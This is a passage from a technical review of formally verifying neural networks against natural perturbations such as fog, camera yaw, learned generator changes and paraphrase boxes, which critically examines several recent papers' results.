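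Two renders cannot represent every kind of weather. Ghalan and colleagues left out CARLA's rain because it changes randomly from frame to frame. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes falling snow as hard to capture with a simple formula and instead uses image generators trained on data.

### Strengths that change along the road

The arterial network trained on all conditions drove cleanly in fog and at night but earned neither certificate. In both conditions, no single strength applied along the whole road pushed the network past the tolerance. But the test also allows the strength to vary from point to point, and Ghalan and colleagues found combinations that raised the average to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night.

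For example, suppose the steering error at one point is 1.2 times the tolerance when s = 0.4 and 0.2 times the tolerance when s = 1, and these errors are swapped at a second point. If the strength s is the same at both points, the average error is 0.7 times the tolerance at either setting. If s = 0.4 at the first point and s = 1 at the second, the average is 1.2 times the tolerance.

The refusals are therefore correct for the set the verifier was given, and a tighter bound would not reverse them. But the set includes conditions that no lap could contain, since night cannot fall and lift again every 14 metres, the distance between sampled points. Fog does come in banks, and the refusal for fog may still be a useful warning. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for this road, and none passed a stricter driving test. Every network that reached the fog laps failed on them.

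The size of this set also makes the method look more powerful than it is. Ten strengths at each of 133 points give 10^133 combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues describe as impossible to drive or sample. But the error at each point depends only on the strength at that point, so finding the worst average error among all these combinations takes only 1,330 runs of the network, one for each strength at each point. Averaging the largest error at each point gives the worst drift in one direction, and averaging the smallest gives the worst drift in the other. The verifier also covers the strengths between the ten.

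The engineer can test a single strength for the whole road by reusing the existing bounds and swapping the last two steps. The original test takes the worst of the 16 sub-intervals at each point, then averages over the road. If the engineer instead averages over the road within each sub-interval, then takes the worst of the 16 averages, the result is a sound bound for any constant strength. The two refused cases might then pass, since their worst single strengths were within tolerance. For fog banks, the engineer could limit the difference in strength between neighbouring points to, say, 0.1, which would allow gradual changes but exclude sudden jumps.

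## Camera position and viewing angle

When a camera turns, the scene shifts across the picture and every pixel shows a different point in the world, whereas fog, dimming and blur change pixel values without moving the scene. The LARD 2.0 runway pictures are 1024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, so the focal length is 512/tan 30° = 887 pixels. If that camera turns 1° to the right, the scene at the centre of the picture moves 887 × tan 1° = 15.5 pixels to the left, and a shift of one pixel was already far too large for the usual pixel boxes.

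The angle alone determines all of these changes, so the pictures a camera could take while turning through 1° form a single curve in the space of all pictures. The verifier needs a description of this curve that is simple enough to use and tight enough for the proof to succeed.

### From the camera's pose to a pixel's value

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive such a description for flat scenes such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. They work at Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, and Safe Intelligence, a neural network verification company. Their method starts from a homography, the map between two views of the same plane:

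H = K (R − t·nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length f and the centre of its picture (x_c, y_c). R and t are the camera's rotation and movement between the two views, n is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and d determines the plane's distance from the first camera position. Multiplying H by a pixel position (u, v, 1) gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third accounts for perspective and gives the pixel's position in the new view.

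To fill in a pixel of the new picture, the method runs the map backwards and finds where that pixel's content was in the original. For a yaw of ψ, with no other movement, the original position is

u₀ = x_c + f·(f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

v₀ = y_c + f·(v − y_c) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

A yaw stretches the picture as well as shifting it. For a pixel 400 columns to the right of the centre and 200 rows below it, with f = 887 and ψ = 1°, the denominator is 879.9, so u₀ is 418.8 columns to the right of the centre and v₀ is 201.6 rows below it. The content there has moved 18.8 pixels sideways and 1.6 vertically, while the content at the centre has moved only sideways, by 15.5 pixels.

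The position (418.8, 201.6) falls between pixels, so the method interpolates by taking a weighted average of the four nearest ones. This makes the pixel's value a nonlinear function of the angle. Suppose the centre pixel and its two neighbours to the right have values 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, as across a white line one pixel wide. As the camera turns right, the centre pixel's value rises from 0.3 to 0.9 at 0.065° and falls back to 0.3 at 0.129°. Over a full degree, the sampled position crosses about 15 pixel columns, and the slope of the function can change abruptly at each one.

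### Straight lines around a bent curve

The added layers that handled dimming work less well here. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, note that building a rotation from such layers gives looser bounds with standard verifiers. They instead bound each pixel's value above and below with straight-line functions of the angle. Because all the pixels share the same angle, these bounds capture how the pixels change together.

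Let δ be the distance in pixels that the white line has moved. As δ goes from 0 to 2, the value rises from 0.3 to a peak of 0.9 at δ = 1, then falls back to 0.3. Interval bounds give [0.3, 0.9] for every δ in this range. One sloping line above the curve and one below are no tighter, because any upper line high enough to include the peak leaves at least as much area between the bounds. Two upper lines, 0.3 + 0.6δ and 1.5 − 0.6δ, match the curve exactly and halve the area that the interval bounds enclose.

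The method finds such lines automatically by computing the pixel's value at sampled angles. For each line, it then solves a small optimisation problem that places the line as close as possible to the samples without crossing any of them. This line is only a candidate, because the curve may cross it between samples.

The method then makes the candidate sound by shifting it. Suppose the samples are at δ = 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2, where the values are 0.3, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, take a flat candidate at 0.75. It clears every sample but misses the peak. Let J be the height of the curve above the candidate, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast J can change. Between two samples a and b, J cannot exceed

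(J(a) + J(b))/2 + L·(b − a)/2.

Here L is 0.6 per pixel, so the limit between 0.75 and 1.5 is (0 − 0.15)/2 + 0.6 × 0.75/2 = 0.15. Raising the candidate by 0.15 puts it at 0.9, exactly on the peak. Usually the first limit is too high, so the program keeps splitting the stretch until the limit is within a small tolerance of the largest overshoot it has found. It then shifts the line by that overshoot plus the tolerance.

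The proof depends on L being large enough. With L = 0.3, the same calculation would give a shift of only 0.04 and leave most of the peak outside. L has to include the slopes of both the candidate line and the curve, but the code had left out the candidate line's slope, according to errata that Durand and colleagues published in April 2026. The errata don't mention rerunning the experiments.

Two lines above and two below cannot follow a curve with many peaks, because the region they enclose has to be convex. Batten and colleagues found that adding a second line on each side helped most on curves with a single sharp bend. On a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, it raised the share of images proved robust to a 10° rotation from 20 to 48 per cent. The second line helps less when the verifier also splits the range of angles. In a test that cut a 30° rotation into ten pieces,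 it added 2.1 percentage points, while a better verifier with extra constraints added 3.

A counterexample may not be real, because the lines also enclose pictures that no rotation or shear would produce. On a small network with images sheared by up to 20 per cent, Batten and colleagues used single lines to prove robustness for 20 per cent of images and found counterexamples for the other 80 per cent. With two lines, the figures were 26 and 74 per cent. If the proofs are sound, the single-line counterexamples for three of the 50 images were not real shears. As with blur, running the network on the truly transformed picture shows whether a counterexample is real.

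### Results for flat scenes

The summary of the Joby study reports up to 89 per cent less time and bounds up to 7 per cent tighter than with the earlier method, but the two figures come from different tests. Durand and colleagues used ordinary rotations of the picture in both tests because the earlier method cannot handle perspective. For 5° rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the average time fell from 910 to 99 seconds, but the bounds were only 1 per cent tighter. For 20° rotations, the time fell by 40 per cent and the bounds were 7 per cent tighter.

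They then applied the perspective bounds to networks from the verification competition, using 100 images per dataset. The table shows the share of images they verified for one network per dataset.

| Camera change | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
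| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertically, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues attribute the better results for roll and sideways movement partly to simpler geometry. Both are affine, so they keep parallel lines parallel. But their formula for vertical movement is also affine, and they proved robustness to it for only 24 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Training probably matters too, since it often includes rotated pictures.

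Some images are unproved because their queries timed out, which does not show that the network fails on them. This happened to 178 of the 600 traffic-sign queries and to half of the yaw queries on a wider CIFAR-10 network. The camera that took the pictures is unknown, so Durand and colleagues chose a focal length that made the changes reasonable, and the angles do not describe a real camera. The angles at which their formula breaks down imply a field of view of at most about 36°, so a yaw of 5° moves the picture by at least 13 per cent of its width.

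Simulating such a move leaves a gap at one edge of the image, where a real camera would see more of the scene. The way the gap is filled affects the result. For CIFAR-10 and yaws of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues verified 34 per cent of images when they filled the gap with black and 42 per cent when they reflected the image at its edge. An engineer who has wider images can avoid the problem by transforming them before cropping.

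For the small colour images of CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 1,859 seconds on average and using them for verification took 41 seconds, both on a laptop. A LARD 2.0 picture has about 1,000 times as many values, so computing its bounds at the same rate would take about three weeks.

### When the scene is not flat

Durand and colleagues assume that the scene is flat, the lens distortion is known, and no object hides part of the plane as the camera moves. The flat-scene assumption matters only if the camera changes position. For a pure rotation, t is 0, so the formula no longer depends on the plane and H = K R K⁻¹ is correct for any scene.

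If the camera from the first example moves 10 cm sideways while facing a traffic sign 10 m away, the sign shifts by 887 × 0.1/10 = 8.9 pixels, but a building 50 m away shifts by only 1.8. A homography for the sign's plane moves everything by 8.9 pixels, which puts the building 7 pixels from where it should be. If the network's input includes the background, the proof covers images the camera would not produce. Cropping tightly around the sign removes most of this error.

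Errors in the lens correction are smaller but also affect rotations. If the correction is wrong by half a pixel, the value of a pixel at the edge of white paint can be off by 0.3. The engineer can allow for this by widening each pixel's bounds, which makes the proof harder.

### A runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether a runway is visible, which would help a pilot choose whether to continue an approach. They shrank LARD images to 32 by 32 pixels to suit the verifier. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. Of the images they checked, they could certify only 16 per cent against movements of 10 cm and 1 per cent against rotations of 1°.

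They interpret this as limited robustness to camera motion, but the motions are tiny at this resolution. If the shrunken images cover 60°, a yaw of 1° moves the centre by half a pixel. Moving 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 150 m away by about a fiftieth of a pixel. The network had also trained on images rotated by up to 10°, so failure on 99 per cent of images after a 1° turn would be surprising.

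Slack in the bounds may explain some of the uncertified images. In the competition experiments the tolerance was 0.01, and the method adds it to every pixel's bounds regardless of camera motion. Each pixel can then vary independently by up to about 0.01, which amounts to a pixel box with a radius of about 2.5/255, wider than the smaller of the two usual boxes for CIFAR-10. If the runway experiment used the same tolerance, the verifier had to prove robustness to this box as well as to camera motion, and the network was not trained for that. Durand and colleagues don't report how many of the uncertified images had counterexamples. Running the network at a few hundred real angles per image would show how many truly fail, and repeating the proofs with a tolerance of 0.001 would show how much the slack reduces the number of certified images.

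### Searching for the worst roll

Deciding whether a runway is visible is much easier than working out where the aircraft is. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe of Airbus test the chain described earlier, which calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners. They search for the camera roll and image contrast that cause the largest position error.

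They count an error above 1,000 m as a failure. This limit is very lenient for a landing system, since the narrower of the two runway domains described earlier starts 150 m from the runway. The median error was already about 200 m without any added roll or contrast change.

A gradient attack, the standard way to search for failures, measures how the error changes around the current angle and moves in the direction that increases it. It did no better than trying random angles when only roll varied, and did worse when roll and contrast varied together. With roll limited to ±10° and contrast to 0.7–1.4, its median error levelled off at around 500 m.

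Gradient attacks can miss the worst camera angle, partly because each pixel's value follows a curve with bends as the angle changes. The slope at one angle leads only to the nearest peak in the model's loss, which may be far lower than the highest. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, cite similar evidence from image classification and use a grid of camera positions instead. A team that tested its system only with gradient attacks would overestimate its robustness.

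Theau and Ducoffe had more success with GeoRobust, a global search that needs no gradients. It builds on the DIRECT algorithm, which divides the range of angles into intervals, measures the error in the middle of each, and then splits the intervals that seem most likely to contain the worst case. DIRECT does not require a known limit on how fast the error can change. When GeoRobust searched over roll and contrast together, the median error it found passed 1,000 m within two seconds. In a test on 100 images with roll of up to 15° either way, the intervals still under consideration shrank to less than 20 per cent of the range within ten iterations.

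### Why pruning 80 per cent is not a proof

Theau and Ducoffe suggest passing the remaining fifth of the range to an exact verifier. They argue that the intervals the search retains always contain the worst case, provided the error's rate of change has a limit. Standard DIRECT does not guarantee this. If two intervals have the same width and their midpoint errors are 500 m and 400 m, any assumed limit on the rate of change adds the same amount to both estimates, so DIRECT always ranks the first as worse and splits it first. The second could still contain a narrow peak of 1,200 m.

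DIRECT can return to the second interval later. If it runs forever, it samples the whole range ever more densely, and the largest error it has found approaches the true maximum. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the gap between the two after any finite number of iterations. A gradient attack also found no failures at some approach distances with up to 45° of roll. The study calls this a guaranteed robustness zone, but the result does not rule out failures that the attack missed.

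A proof needs a numerical limit on the rate of change. If the position error could change by at most 400 m per degree and were 700 m in the middle of a 1° interval, it could not exceed 900 m anywhere in that interval. The homography method can calculate such a limit for every pixel from the formula. For the landing system, Theau and Ducoffe argue that a finite limit exists under certain conditions, but they do not calculate it.

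One of those conditions is that the same box keeps the highest confidence score, because the system uses the highest-scoring box. Suppose the correct runway scores 0.71 and a parallel one 0.70 at a roll of 4.0°, and the order reverses by 4.1°. Somewhere in between, the system switches runways and its position estimate jumps by hundreds of metres. No finite bound on the rate of change holds across a jump, so samples on either side cannot limit the error between them. The error also jumps when the detector loses the runway, which the study scores as an error of 5,000 m.

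Theau and Ducoffe leave out sideways shifts of the picture for this reason. But a roll can also make the detector switch from one box to another or lose the runway, and these are among the most important failures to find. To deal with switching, a proof could first show that one box keeps the highest score throughout an interval, then bound the position calculated from that box. If no box keeps the highest score throughout, the proof would have to bound the position for every box that could have the highest score.

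### Certificates from many viewpoints

Statistical methods avoid both the flat scene and the need to bound every layer of the network. Hu and colleagues (2022) replace a classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original classifier's scores over pictures taken from many randomly shifted camera positions. The averages change slowly as the camera moves, which makes a certificate possible. If the random shifts along one axis have standard deviation σ, the label provably stays the same for every movement smaller than

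(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's average score, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If only two labels share the score, certifying movements up to σ requires the winner to have at least 84 per cent of it.

To generate the pictures, the researchers built MetaRoom, a set of simulated rooms, each with one of 20 household objects on a table. A dense cloud of coloured points describes each room, so a program can draw the view from any position, including parts of the room that the object hides from other positions. With 1,000 sampled positions per image and 99 per cent confidence, they certified the correct label for 81.7 per cent of test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. When the camera turned left or right (yaw) by up to 2.5°, their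 best result was 96.7 per cent.

At 99 per cent confidence, a certificate can occasionally be wrong, which *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* considers unacceptable in safety-critical uses. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which a robot can use only if it has a three-dimensional model of its surroundings or moves its camera around before every decision. Hu and colleagues (2022) tried the second option with a robot arm, averaging over ten camera positions. The smoothed classifier withstood the test movements at zero to four more of the 114 test poses than the original classifier, depending on the axis. They computed no certificates for the arm.

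*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to shake the camera. Its classifier averages over copies of a single picture with random noise added to the pixels. Before deployment, the method renders the scene at camera positions so closely spaced that, when the camera is anywhere between two neighbouring positions, each pixel has the value it has at one of the two. If the neighbouring pictures differ by less than the noise-averaged classifier can tolerate, the label stays the same at every position in between.

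| Movement along the depth axis | Smoothing over camera positions | Smoothing over pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures to draw for 10 mm | 10,000 | 3,500 |
| Images certified at 10 mm | 49.1% | 39.2% |
| Images certified at 20 mm | 47.5% | 30.0% |

The method in the 2023 paper certified 39.2 per cent of images. The certified accuracy of about 80 per cent in the paper's summary is relative to the older method's result. The older method also did much worse in this comparison than in its own study, where it certified 81.7 per cent at 100 mm. A likely reason is that the comparison used classifiers trained on noisy images instead of images from moved cameras.

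Both methods need a point cloud of the scene. A variant of the second works from a single image with depth measurements, but it needs about 6,000 rendered images and an extra assumption about the parts of the scene the single image does not show. Hu and colleagues (2023) certify movement along one axis at a time and have not checked their rendered images against images from a real camera.

Rotating a stored picture instead of redrawing the scene requires another correction, as Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) show in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. Rotating a picture by 3° and then by 2° does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 5°, because each step interpolates and rounds. A certificate based on averaging has to bound that difference too.

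MetaRoom also shows that worst-case proofs currently cover much narrower ranges than smoothing does. The smoothed classifiers were certified for ranges about 10,000 times as wide as those in the competition, where verifiers must cover every position with certainty. The networks differ, so this is not a direct comparison of methods, but only the wider range is large enough to matter for a camera on a moving robot.

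## Conditions that have no formula

All the picture sets so far came from something an engineer could write down or render, such as a blend, a kernel or a homography. Even the blur network in the wildfire detector imitated a function that the manufacturer already had. Nobody has an equation for dirt on a lens, the look of an unfamiliar street, a stranger's handwriting or all the ways of rewording a question, but people can collect examples of them. The usual method is to train a generator, a network that produces such examples from a few internal inputs called latent variables. As with the added layers for fog and blur, the engineer attaches the generator G to the front of the network under test, f, and the verifier tries to prove that

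f(G(x, z)) satisfies P for every z in Z,

where x is a known picture or position and Z is a region of latent values. Unlike fog density or blur width, though, the latent variables have no meaning that anyone chose, and the set contains whatever images G happens to produce over Z.

### Learning a change from pairs of pictures

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train the generator on pairs, each made up of a clean picture and the same picture after the change, such as a street sign with and without snow. During training, an encoder condenses the changed picture into eight numbers. A decoder receives the clean picture and those eight numbers and tries to rebuild the changed one. Since the decoder already has the clean picture, the eight numbers mostly have to describe the change. A third network looks only at the clean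 picture x and predicts the mean μ(x) and the spread σ(x) that the eight numbers usually have. Once training ends, the decoder serves as the generator, and the uncertainty set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

This latent ball is centred on the typical change, so the clean picture may lie outside it. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues slanted handwritten digits by shearing them with strengths from 0.2 to 1.0. A small δ there probably covers moderately slanted digits but not barely slanted ones. δ = 0.1 also represents different amounts of change for fog and blur, because σ(x) and G differ from case to case.

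### Why sigmoids stalled the verifiers

Image generators usually end with an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values within limits. The generators here apply the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), to each output value, so a digit needs 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 picture needs 3,072. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid stays curved however often a verifier splits it. Earlier work on verifying generators avoided this problem by using only generators made of straight pieces. Some verifiers accepted sigmoids, but they enclosed each curve between straight lines once and could not tighten those lines if the proof failed.

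Suppose the input v to one sigmoid lies between −2 and 2, so its output, a pixel value, lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Two parallel lines enclose the sigmoid curve over this range, with slope 0.105, the curve's slope at both ends. At v = 0 the true pixel value is 0.5, but the lines allow anything from 0.33 to 0.67. The verifier may then return a counterexample that depends on a pixel value of 0.67 at v = 0, which the generator cannot produce.

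Wu and colleagues' program then adds a bent line that meets the curve at v = 0 and stays on or above it everywhere else. In this example the line is 0.5 + 0.19v for negative v and 0.5 + 0.25v for positive v, which rules out the false counterexample. A bent line has two straight pieces, so the underlying verifier, Marabou, can split on it as it would on a ReLU. The program tries the proof again, repeating this process until it finds a proof or a genuine counterexample, or runs out of time. It adds at most 30 bent lines in the first round and doubles that limit each round. Adding them to every sigmoid at the start gave worse results.

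Across ten pairings of a generator with a classifier, this refinement raised the average size of the largest provable ball by only 5 to 13 per cent compared with Marabou alone. In one pairing, the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

### Proofs over learned changes

Wu and colleagues then checked 100 correctly classified pictures for each of ten changes, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many pictures had labels they proved stable for six of the changes.

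| Pictures | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The missing cases include both counterexamples and timeouts.

Even the widest of these balls, with δ = 0.5, may be narrow. The eight numbers in z are modelled as draws from a standard normal distribution. If each number may move by up to δ independently of the others, which is the interpretation that gives the largest ball, the chance that all eight stay within 0.5 is about 1 in 2,000. A ball containing 99 per cent of draws would need a δ of about 3.2. Coverage is better if most of the latent variables hardly affect the picture. If only one did, δ = 0.5 would cover 38 per cent of the changes expected under the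 model.

Training made a larger difference than refinement. For sheared digits at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues proved 62 per cent of labels stable after ordinary training and 87 per cent after training on images from a generator that had learned the shear. Such a result warrants caution when the same generator is used for training and for the proof, because anything it leaves out is missing from both.

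All ten changes in the study also have formulas. Wu and colleagues made their training pictures with code adapted from the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the experiments test whether a verifier can search a learned set, not whether a generator can learn real snow or dirt. Collecting pairs of real photographs is expensive, as the paper acknowledges, because someone has to photograph the same street in different conditions.

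Searching the learned set is no longer the main difficulty. The 2026 verification competition included 72 problems built with this framework, all on sheared digits, with an average time limit of five minutes. Ladner and colleagues list eleven of the thirteen tools as entrants for this benchmark. The other two, Bright and nnenum, are designed for ReLU networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can now split on sigmoids too, and its combined score on camera positions and learned generators implies that it failed on at most three of these 72 problems.

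### From a position to an image

For a moving vehicle, a generator that starts from the vehicle's position is more useful than one that starts from a stored picture. In 2022 Sydney Katz and three co-authors built a position-based generator for an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the steering system. A camera on the wing takes a picture, and software shrinks it to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. A network uses these to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a short formula converts the estimates into a steering angle.

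Katz and her co-authors replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from those of the X-Plane flight simulator. The generator's inputs are the distance from the centreline, the heading error and two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8. The latent variables represent everything else that differs between frames, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. The generator and controller together form a network with only four inputs, so the researchers could divide the starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and verify each cell separately. To make the computation feasible, they trained a smaller network to copy the generator. The proof therefore relies on an approximation of the generator, which itself approximates the simulator's camera.

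In 2025 Feiyang Cai and two co-authors applied the same idea to a car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Their verifier left 38 per cent of the starting distances and speeds undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of the grey-image version using Cai's generator. They proved 6,536 safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. The crashes are weak evidence about the effect of the images, because by the benchmark's figures even full braking could not stop the car in about 32 per cent of the cells. The proofs also cover very little variation in appearance. The generator has four latent variables, and the benchmark lets each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If the generator trained on standard normal values, as is common, that range contains about four in a billion of the combinations it trained on.

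Researchers have since responded to the problem of meaningless latent variables in opposite ways. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove them, so that each position produces exactly one image. They train the generator both to match the real image's pixels and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. This addresses the weakness that ruled out the fog formula in the steering study, where similar-looking images led to different steering. However, the generator needs retraining whenever the controller changes. Their test systems are simple simulations, such as a cart balancing a pole, in which the position determines the image. For an outdoor camera, a generator with one image per position would leave out variation in lighting, dirt and the other conditions this section covers.

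Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them physical meanings. In their colour version of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. They recorded it for each training image from the CARLA driving simulator, and designed the generator so that the car's position controls the layout of the scene while the sun mainly affects its colours and brightness. With this generator they proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe, and 1,825 were still unsettled after 550 GPU-hours. "Safe for every height of the sun" is much clearer than "safe for latent values up to 0.01", and an engineer can check a counterexample by setting the sun's height in the simulator. But someone has to name and record a condition before it can be included, so the proofs don't cover unrecorded variation, such as a wet road.

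### Boxes around paraphrases

Text needs a different construction because a sentence cannot change by a small continuous amount. The safeNLP benchmark uses two collections of sentences, one of which concerns users asking a chatbot whether it is a machine. EU rules require the chatbot to admit that it is, so it must first recognise the question. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the designers made variants of each such question by altering characters and words and by having Vicuna, a language model, rephrase it. They then used an existing network, Sentence-BERT, to convert the variants into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. Each embedding in the benchmark has 30 numbers. The uncertainty set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the property to verify is that a small classifier classifies every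 point in the box as a question of this kind.

The box covers a continuous range of embeddings, but sentences map only to isolated points. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the variants were at (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3). The box would include the corner (0.4, 0.5), which takes its first number from one variant and its second from another, and Sentence-BERT may not map any sentence to that point. In 30 dimensions the box has about a billion such corners. Quite possibly, nobody will ever write a sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, other than the variants the designers used to build it.

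The same box can easily miss real paraphrases, because a new one has to fall between the variants' lowest and highest values on all 30 numbers. With n variants, a new paraphrase from the same source falls within the range for any one number with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the 30 numbers vary independently, it falls inside the box with probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^30.

| Variants used to build the box | Chance that the next paraphrase falls inside |
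|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

Real embeddings are unlikely to vary independently, and any correlation could raise these figures considerably. But people asking a chatbot whether it is human don't phrase the question as Vicuna does, which could lower the figures. Collecting questions from real users and counting how many fall inside would be a simple test of coverage.

The winning tool settled every safeNLP problem, but the designers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside these same boxes, which makes the proofs easier to find. The proofs also start from the embedding, so they don't cover Sentence-BERT. If a typo that nobody sampled moves a question's embedding out of the box, the proof doesn't apply to that question. Counterexamples are hard to use because each is a list of 30 numbers with no sentence attached, so nobody can judge whether it corresponds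 to anything a user might write.

### The generator's images and the camera's

The main objection to all these methods is that the proof covers generated images, while the deployed network will receive images from a camera. If the generator produces an image no camera would record, the result may be a false counterexample, which a person can inspect and dismiss. Wu and colleagues consider such counterexamples useful because they show whether the classifier or the generator needs more work. If the generator fails to produce an image the camera will record, the proof can still succeed without anyone learning that a case was missing. Such omissions are most likely for rare conditions, because few training examples contain them.

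Engineers can measure the generator's error and add it to the set, as with the wildfire blur network. For each camera image held back from training, they search for the latent values that bring the generator closest to it. If those values lie outside Z, Z is too small. The remaining pixel differences determine the error allowance η for each pixel. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that supports this approach. If the generator is trained well enough, then with high probability a real changed picture lies within some distance β of a generated one whose latent values lie within some radius α. A proof that covered both α and β would therefore cover most real changes, but the proofs by Wu and colleagues have no β term.

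For road scenes, the measured errors are still too large. On held-out frames, Akinwande and colleagues' colour generator has a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is nearly four times 8/255, the larger of the usual pixel-box radii, and some pixels must have even larger errors. Their best generator for the taxiing images has an error of 0.032, about the same as 8/255. They compared both generators with simulated frames and state that no formal guarantee connects either one to a camera. Even if a proof with the error term succeeded, a kind of dirt absent from the held-out images could cause an error larger than η.

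Geng and colleagues instead put a statistical limit on the error's effect on the vehicle. They run the system twice from the same starting point, once with the true images and once with generated ones, and record the largest gap between the two paths. After many such pairs of runs, they use the same ranking argument as for the 999 sensor comparisons to find a value that the next gap will stay below with 95 per cent probability. They then widen the verifier's final range by that value.

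The table shows the share of successful starting cells that the verifier could still approve.

| System | Without the allowance | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 96% | 94% |
| Swinging pendulum | 93% | 65% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 85% | 13% |

The collapse for the cart comes from the size of the allowance. The pole has to finish within 12° (0.209 radians) of upright. After the allowance of 0.093 radians is subtracted, the verifier has to prove that the pole finishes within 0.116 radians (6.7°). Part of this loss seems avoidable, because Geng and colleagues add up the errors in all the measured quantities and apply the total to the angle alone. An allowance calculated from only the angle errors could only be smaller.

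The 95 per cent figure is an average over starting points, so it does not certify any particular cell. If the starting points are spread evenly over the cart's 3,600 cells, the gap could exceed the allowance every time in 180 of them and the guarantee would still hold. The recorded runs also used images from the simulation's renderer, so the guarantee would not cover a dirty lens. A later version of the paper omits the allowance, states that the proofs hold only for the system with generated images, and lists the transfer to the real system as future work.

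Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, avoid learning the generator by calculating it from the camera's focal length and resolution and the known shape of a flat object. A stop sign, for example, becomes eight polygons. For any camera position and angle, the generator projects the corners of the polygons onto the sensor and finds which pixels fall inside them, producing a black-and-white image. Santa Cruz and colleagues use these images to train networks that estimate the camera's position and angle, with a guaranteed limit on the error. They report that estimates from a real event camera, which records changes in brightness, agreed with that limit.

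The guarantee holds only if the whole object is in view, positions that produce the same image lie close together, and the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Geometry determines where the edges of a clean sign should appear, which is the part of the problem that already had a formula. Dirt, faded paint, glare and stickers are covered only if they fit within the noise allowance, and a branch that hides half the sign does not fit. Geometry provides no way to work out how large that allowance should be.

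## Using probabilities instead of worst cases

Worst-case verification requires a property to hold for every input in the uncertainty set, so a single failing input refutes the property, however unlikely that input is. This is the right standard when an attacker chooses the input. When the uncertainty comes from natural noise, the verdict can be correct but of no use to an engineer making a decision.

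Gaussian noise is the clearest example because it has no hard limit. In the toy network, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the readings are x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, and the property is that h2 stays above 0. If each sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, the property fails only when the errors close the gap of 0.5 between the readings, which is about 35 standard deviations of the difference between the errors. The chance of this is less than 1 in 10^270, but a verifier that had to cover every possible error would return "violated". Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* that existing range methods can hardly handle such noise.

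An engineer can truncate the noise to a box that contains 99.9 per cent of it and verify the property over that box. If the proof succeeds, the property fails at most 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer still doesn't know whether failures are common or extremely rare.

Probabilistic verification answers that question. Given a distribution for the input x, it computes two numbers L and U such that

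L ≤ P(f(x) breaks the property) ≤ U,

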